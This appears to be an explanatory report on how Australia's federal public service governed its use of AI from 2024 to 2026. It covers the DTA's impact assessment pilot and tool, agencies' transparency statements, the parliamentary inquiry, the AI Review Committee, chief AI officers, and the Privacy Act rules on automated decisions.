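An assessment contact officer first described the use case, its purpose and its expected benefits, and considered whether a non-AI alternative would work. Poole said that a service without AI might be cheaper or more secure, as quoted in FST Media's *DTA pilots AI assurance framework with select depts., agencies*.

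The officer then used the same matrix as the policy to rate nine risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy, harm to people or the environment, and loss of public confidence in government. If every risk was low, the officer could recommend stopping there, but an executive sponsor had to agree in writing. According to the DTA's *Threshold assessment*, a single medium rating was enough to require a full assessment, unless the agency changed the project or its safeguards until every risk was low.

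This was much stricter than the policy's test for notifying the DTA. Even with a human checking its work, the emergency payments system would still need a full assessment, because its risk was medium. The matrix also gives a medium rating to a harm that is insignificant but almost certain, so even a trivial harm could lead to a full assessment.

The full assessment took the officer through the ethics principles. Most of the DTA's questions required a yes, a no or "not applicable", with an explanation. For example:

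- Does the agency have a clear definition of a fair outcome, and a way to measure fairness?
- Can it explain why the data suits the purpose?
- Can staff intervene or safely switch the system off?
- Will people know that they are dealing with AI or relying on its output?
- Is there a timely way to challenge an administrative action that the system influenced?

The question about challenging decisions is the most relevant to Robodebt. Officers had to ensure that anyone who lost an entitlement could seek a review or contest the decision in another effective way.

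The form also had space for the names of the people responsible for using the system's results, monitoring its performance and governing its data. The DTA recommended that no one person hold all three roles.

#### Who signed off

A qualified legal adviser had to state whether the use case met legal requirements. The officer then listed every medium or high risk, and every question answered "no", for an internal governance body chosen by the agency's head. A "no" did not automatically stop the project. The governance body could accept medium risks, recommend further safeguards or recommend abandoning the project.

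If a risk was still high after that, the agency had to consider an external review, but the DTA's *Internal review and next steps* did not require it to get one. An agency that did get one had to consider the reviewers' recommendations but could choose which to follow. New South Wales had required external reviews above certain risk levels, whereas a federal agency could accept a high risk without one.

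#### What happened in the pilot

Twenty-one agencies volunteered for the pilot. Some had used AI for years, while others had not yet introduced any AI tools. The DTA planned to run the pilot for two months, then extended it to three.

The agencies reported 43 assessments, although the DTA's breakdown by agency adds up to 42. Twenty-two ended at the screening and 14 went further. Agencies did not specify the type for the other seven. They rated only two use cases as high-risk.

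None of the 14 longer assessments was completed. No legal adviser finished the legal review for any of them, and a handful went to an internal governance body but none received its approval. The pilot was therefore a reasonable test of the screening but not of the full assessment, which is meant for riskier systems.

Sixteen agencies returned 23 surveys between them:

- 57% rated the process useful for ensuring responsible use of AI, and only two responses rated it not useful.
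- About two-thirds reported that it had helped them find risks that their existing processes would have missed.
- 41% reported that it had led to changes in their project.
- Nearly 90% reported finishing the form within five working days, though one assessment involved more than 20 officials and took over 20 working days.

The 41% figure is perhaps the most encouraging result, because it concerns what people did rather than what they thought of the form. But it is based on only about nine responses, and more than half of the surveys covered only the short screening.

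Rating the risks was the hardest part, reported as a difficulty in 43% of the surveys. Officers had to estimate how dangerous a system was and how well its safeguards would work. In the DTA's *Findings and recommendations*, participants observed that officers "don't know what they don't know", and those with less experience of AI tended to underrate or miss risks.

The screening process had a serious weakness, because an officer who failed to notice a risk could end the assessment before a lawyer or governance body saw it. The DTA acknowledged that this might be one reason so few use cases went on to a full assessment, along with the short timetable and agencies' preference for simple uses of AI. Some of the 22 use cases that stopped at screening may therefore not have been low-risk.

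Legal review caused problems because lawyers wanted to know exactly what they were approving and usually needed several weeks. Some agencies would also have had to pay for outside advice. Participants found it easier to get executive approval from a chief information officer than from an executive in a policy or business area, who needed more briefing.

Some agencies thought the rules covered too much. They told the DTA that almost anything in government could "materially influence" a decision, and they objected to reviewing dozens of existing systems. The DTA was willing to narrow the wording about decisions. It was not willing to exempt existing systems, but it proposed giving agencies time to review them.

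The DTA also used the pilot to consider whether government needed a central body to oversee high-risk uses. It found no strong evidence for one, since agencies had reported only two such uses. That low count is a weak argument against a central body, because volunteers had mostly chosen simple projects and inexperienced officers had underrated risks. Despite its earlier finding, the DTA (2025) was preparing an AI Review Committee by December 2025 to advise on high-risk cases.

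#### From pilot to impact assessment tool

The DTA (2025) published its report on 17 November 2025, a year after the pilot ended, and released a revised form two weeks later. The agency renamed it the AI impact assessment tool, partly because people had confused the pilot framework with the national one.

The most important change was to the screening, where officers must now rate inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards. Under the DTA's *Threshold assessment outcome*, an agency with a medium or high risk can avoid a full assessment only by changing the system's scope or function or by dropping the project, and no longer by adding a safeguard.

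The agency with the emergency payments system would therefore have to rate it as though nobody checked the applications marked less urgent. If the overall rating were high, the DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* would require a board or senior executive to oversee the system, and the agency to report it to the DTA after deciding to deploy it.

The revised tool has 12 sections instead of 11. An approving officer has replaced the executive sponsor at the screening stage, and the DTA suggests that agencies consider legal advice before starting a full assessment rather than at the end.

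The assessment is also becoming compulsory. Under version 2.0 of the policy, agencies have until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing use cases within its scope. They can use the DTA's tool or build all the tool's provisions into their own process, and must finish each assessment before deploying the system. Agencies still decide whether to deploy, and the DTA's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) warns them not to treat the tool as authorising any use of AI.

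## Criticism, compliance and the rules that followed, 2024 to 2026

### Reactions to the 2024 policy

Technology companies liked the federal AI policy of 2024 more than academics did. The Australian Information Industry Association welcomed it that August as an example for the rest of the economy (AIIA 2024). Simon Bush, the association's chief executive, was pleased that the policy placed obligations on agencies "so they can't avoid the guardrails". He overstated the policy's force, since agencies only had to name an official and publish a statement.

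The Community and Public Sector Union complained to a parliamentary inquiry that it was unclear how much AI the APS was using. In the union's survey of APS workers from August to October 2024, 12% of respondents used AI to help with their work, according to the Parliament of Australia. Of 40 public bodies that answered the inquiry committee's questions, 24 were using generative AI. Both figures could be right, because an agency counts as a user even if only a few of its staff have access. Neither figure covers what the systems did or whose cases they affected.

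The harshest criticism came from ADM+S, a publicly funded research centre on automated decision-making. In *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) argued that the government's rules for itself were weaker than the voluntary ones drafted for private companies. They thought there were too many overlapping frameworks and wanted one coordinating body with the power to impose and monitor requirements.

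They also argued that AI and simpler automation affect people in similar ways. For years the government had used a statistical formula to score jobseekers' risk of long-term unemployment. They understood that the formula's replacement used machine learning for the same purpose. Jobseekers can't see how either score works, but only the newer one clearly counts as AI.

They had also found many systems that could technically run without a human. An agency could therefore automate a decision without buying or rebuilding anything, and the public and senior officials might not notice.

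### The parliamentary inquiry

The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, which scrutinises government spending and administration, ran the inquiry. It reported in early March 2025, days after the deadline for transparency statements. The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* contains four:

- The annual APS staff census should ask which AI and automated systems people use, what they use them for and what training they have had.
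- Within 12 months, the government should convene a working group to consider a standalone AI law, mandatory rules for the public sector, compulsory training and who would enforce the rules. The rules should forbid the use of AI for surveillance of public sector staff and set limits on its role in decisions.
- Parliament should pass an Act creating a joint committee on AI, which would have to approve any Commonwealth rules or guidelines on public servants' use of the technology.
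- Government guidance should define the different kinds of AI clearly and treat them separately.

The census questions would have been a fairly easy way to address the union's complaint. The proposed joint committee was far more radical, because it would have given members of Parliament a veto over documents that the DTA could otherwise issue on its own. Needing the committee's approval for every revision would also have made it hard to make changes quickly, as the taskforce did when it rewrote the ChatGPT guidance less than five months after its release.

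In the Parliament of Australia's *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*, inquiry chair Linda Burney warned that AI could soon outpace the government's ability to introduce coordinated rules.

### Which agencies published a statement

Only 55 agencies met the AI transparency deadline of 28 February 2025, according to Information Age's *Government agencies fail AI transparency test*. InnovationAus' *Dozens of agencies miss major AI transparency deadline* reported that almost 40% missed it.

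Most of the others published later. On 31 March 2026, the DTA (2026) reported that all 94 agencies subject to the requirement had met it, and that another 20 had published voluntarily.

Outside researchers found more gaps, mainly because they counted more agencies as subject to the policy. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, collected 110 statements but listed 30 other bodies that may have been required to publish one but apparently hadn't. Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, searched the websites of 174 bodies in November 2025. They found 101 statements, found none for 72 bodies, and excluded one body because of a restructure.

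Neither 30 nor 72 is a count of breaches, because the policy only encouraged some bodies to publish. The list of 174 almost certainly included many such bodies, since the government's mid-2026 requirement for chief AI officers applied to only 106 non-corporate entities. The list of 30 included the National Disability Insurance Agency, which was also only encouraged to publish.

In November 2025 the DTA gave Weatherall and colleagues a list of 92 supposedly compliant agencies, but the list had problems too. One agency on it, the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, had ceased operations in 2014, and the researchers could find neither a statement from it nor a website. Five others were parliamentary bodies that they thought the policy did not cover.

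The DTA had shared that list after *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* (Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall, 2025) gave early results. The full report in February 2026 recommended an official register with links to every statement, and the DTA launched one seven weeks later.

An agency that ignored the policy faced no penalty. Weatherall and colleagues also doubted that anyone could enforce the policy in court, because Australian judges are reluctant to treat a breach of policy as a breach of law.

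### How informative the statements are

The statements are short but not easy to read. Pan and colleagues found a median length of 498 words and a reading level suited to someone with a university education. Their plain-language test was rather strict, since it counted words such as "assess" and "prepare" as bureaucratic. Other documents from the same departments did only slightly better.

Some agencies left out required information. Of the 110 statements that Weatherall and colleagues read, 14 did not address human oversight, and seven of those came from agencies that were using AI. In five other cases, it was unclear whether the agency used AI. The eSafety Commissioner's office, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI" in various functions.

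Another 14 agencies said they used no AI. Some may have been mistaken. *AI transparency in Government leaderboard*, a review by the law firm Mallesons, found an agency that made the same claim while offering text-to-speech on its website.

An agency could also meet the requirements without saying much. The DTA's standard asked agencies about uses where the public might interact directly with AI, or feel a significant effect from it, without human review. Nineteen statements simply denied this in similar words. The Treasury's denial, for instance, could mean any of these:

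- The public does not interact with the Treasury's AI.
- AI affects people, but not significantly.
- AI affects people significantly, but a human intervenes.

Weatherall and colleagues criticised the standard for combining separate questions and recommended splitting them. They described its December 2025 replacement as substantially equivalent, so the ambiguity from combining questions probably remains.

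#### Reused wording

Ben Swift of the Australian National University began archiving the statements in November 2025, and his tracker checks them daily. *APS AI Tracker* (Swift, 2025) reports that many agencies adopted the DTA's model statement almost whole. By June 2026, the tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* had recorded 436 changes across 112 statements and found 175 groups of shared passages. It scored the federal health department's statement 0% for original wording.

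APS AI Tracker's *About this tracker* acknowledges that shared wording does not prove who copied whom. APS AI Tracker's *Reading the data* reports that several agencies share the earliest recorded date in 41 of the 175 groups. Copying is not necessarily bad, since every agency has to cover the same points and standard wording makes their statements easier to compare. But a statement made up entirely of copied sentences is unlikely to explain much about one agency's work.

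#### Commitments added and dropped

Agencies can also weaken a promise without announcing it. The tracker's summaries of changes help readers spot this, but an AI model writes them and they may contain mistakes.

According to the APS AI Tracker, the Department of Education in April 2026 dropped a promise that people contacting it would not encounter a chatbot. In October, it added a statement that it ran no AI service that dealt directly with the public. It also narrowed a commitment not to use AI for automated decision-making to one not to let AI make final decisions. The new wording allows AI to recommend a decision that a staff member then approves.

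The Department of Veterans' Affairs, by contrast, had ruled out AI decisions entirely by the end of October 2026, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*. It had previously ruled them out only where there was no appropriate human oversight. In February it had removed a promise to review its transparency statement every year. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires annual reviews, although Weatherall and colleagues considered the department exempt because it is in the defence portfolio.

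DISR, the taskforce's other lead agency, greatly expanded its statement on 25 August 2026, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*. The date and text match DISR's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* (2025) on its website. DISR wrote that staff treat AI output as a starting point and "not for decision-making". Later, under the heading "Decision making and administrative action", it listed using AI to prepare draft recommendations. Both can be true if a person makes the final decision, but the first passage alone could easily mislead a reader.

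### What the government changed

Katy Gallagher launched the AI Plan for the Australian Public Service on 11 November 2025. The Department of Finance, the Australian Public Service Commission and the DTA produced it jointly, and they wanted public servants to use AI much more. Version 2.0 of the AI policy followed on 15 December, with stricter rules. Together, they addressed several of the main criticisms:

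| Criticism | Government's answer | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies could choose whether to assess an AI use | Mandatory impact assessments | Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to begin |
| Nobody had a full picture of AI use | A named person for each use, and internal registers | Some agencies have registers |
| Nobody outside an agency checked its riskiest uses | An AI Review Committee | The committee has met, but its advice is not binding |

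Under the planned requirements, each agency would name an accountable person for every AI use case and keep an internal register of those people (Poole 2025). This should help with the union's complaint, at least inside government. The Department of Education had a register of use cases by April 2026 and later explained how it fed into the department's reporting to the DTA. Home Affairs had one by the time of its rewritten statement, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*. The registers are internal, so the public still has to rely on the transparency statements.

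Some agencies planned to take most of 2026 to meet the policy's requirements. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* records that in January the department listed most of its duties under the policy as "in development", with due dates up to December. APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal* records that in June the tribunal, which reviews government decisions, also published a table with December deadlines. It is therefore too early to judge whether mandatory assessment works.

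#### The AI Review Committee

The DTA (2026) announced the committee's members on 22 June 2026. The DTA's Chris Fechner chairs the committee, and the other five members come from the AI Safety Institute, the privacy regulator, the National Office of Cyber Security, the Australian Public Service Commission and the tax office. The committee has since met, according to the DTA's *Media releases*. iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* reported that it would be fully operational by late 2026.

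The committee advises agencies on three kinds of case:

- new uses that an agency still rates as high-risk after safeguards, before deployment
- new uses that an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel, before deployment
- serious incidents, once the agency has finished its own response

An agency can reject the advice, and it has considerable control over what the committee sees. For example, having staff check the results lowered the risk of the system that sorts applications for emergency payments from high to medium. The agency wouldn't have to bring that system to the committee unless it also considered it sensitive, complex or novel. An agency could also delay the review of an incident by refusing to accept that anything had gone wrong, since the committee waits for the agency to finish its own response.

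This is much weaker than the body ADM+S wanted, which could have imposed requirements. Still, the privacy commissioner and the head of the AI Safety Institute have no obvious reason to approve another agency's bad project. Their advice could be hard to ignore if the committee publishes enough of it. The DTA promised to publish the terms of reference and meeting communiqués, but those may not include details of individual cases.

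### Chief AI officers, training and GovAI Chat

Under the plan, each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer from its existing senior leadership by July 2026, according to the Department of Finance's *Establishing Chief AI Officers for the APS*. The chief AI officer's job is to promote AI, while the accountable official under the AI policy focuses on governance and risk.

Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026) reported that 104 of the 106 agencies required to appoint a chief AI officer did so by 1 July. One of the other two was created that day. The total number of appointments, including voluntary ones by corporate entities, rose from 56 to 113 in the final two weeks of June. The officers did not need technical expertise and reportedly received no extra pay.

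The government preferred to give the two roles to different people, so that someone with an interest in caution could challenge someone with an interest in adoption. This did not always work in practice. At the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the chief AI officer reported to the accountable official, according to iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers*. IP Australia, which handles patents and trade marks, gave both roles to one person because it wanted to keep adoption and responsibility for risk together. That is a reasonable argument, but it leaves the agency without anyone whose main job is to challenge adoption.

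Training, once strongly recommended, is now required. More than 100,000 of the almost 200,000 APS staff had completed the basic course by early July 2026, according to Information Age. Completion figures don't measure whether staff can spot a bad answer, which was a common difficulty in the Copilot trial.

GovAI Chat, the government's own chatbot for public servants, was in use in at least two departments by October 2026. Veterans' Affairs listed it as a deployed beta version. The Department of Education let staff enter public information and routine OFFICIAL information into it, but not personal information or anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. These limits are close to the DTA's current advice on public tools, so Education's staff cannot yet enter much more into GovAI Chat than into a public tool.

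### The taskforce and national AI policy

The taskforce was part of a larger effort. The DTA (2023) said it would build on DISR's consultation, "Safe and Responsible AI in Australia". In its January 2024 interim response to that consultation, the government favoured mandatory "guardrails", or legal safeguards, for AI in high-risk settings. Riotact (2024) reported that the government was considering rules on testing, transparency about models and their data, labels for AI-generated content, and training for developers and deployers.

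DISR appointed 12 outside experts to help develop the options. The Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024) reported that their group was due to run until 30 June 2024, which was also the taskforce's last day. In the Department of Finance's *Statement from Data and Digital Ministers*, the ministers who agreed to the national assurance framework that month cited the interim response.

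The guardrails could have imposed legal obligations on the public service, which the taskforce could not do. ADM+S supported the guardrails for that reason and wanted them to apply across the Commonwealth government.

But the government has since chosen to rely mainly on existing law. It published a National AI Plan in December 2025. It later wrote in its response to a Senate inquiry that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks (Australian Government, 2026). It promised to keep reviewing those laws and to establish the AI Safety Institute, which is now part of DISR and tests advanced models. The government had also scrapped a promised AI advisory body, as Johnson (2026) reported in February.

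In mid-2026, both houses of Parliament set up a joint select committee to examine AI's effects on the economy, law, security and society. The opposition proposed it and the government agreed, according to Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*. Each house created the committee by resolution, whereas the audit committee had recommended an Act that would give a committee power to approve the government's AI rules.

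### The law on automated decisions

The Robodebt royal commissioner had called for a legal framework for automated services, but in February 2026 federal agencies still had no specific law governing their use of AI. That month, Weatherall and colleagues described a mixture of general laws and government policies that applied to it.

A narrower change takes effect on 10 December 2026. Under 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act, organisations covered by the Act, including many federal agencies, must include information about automated decision-making in their privacy policies. The duty also covers automated systems that don't use AI, so it could apply to a system like Robodebt, which the AI policy probably would not cover.

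It covers only part of what the commissioner recommended. A privacy policy could provide some of the plain-language explanation she wanted, but not independent inspection of the algorithms or a way to seek review. Someone with a false debt might learn that a computer had calculated it, but would still have to rely on existing law to challenge it.
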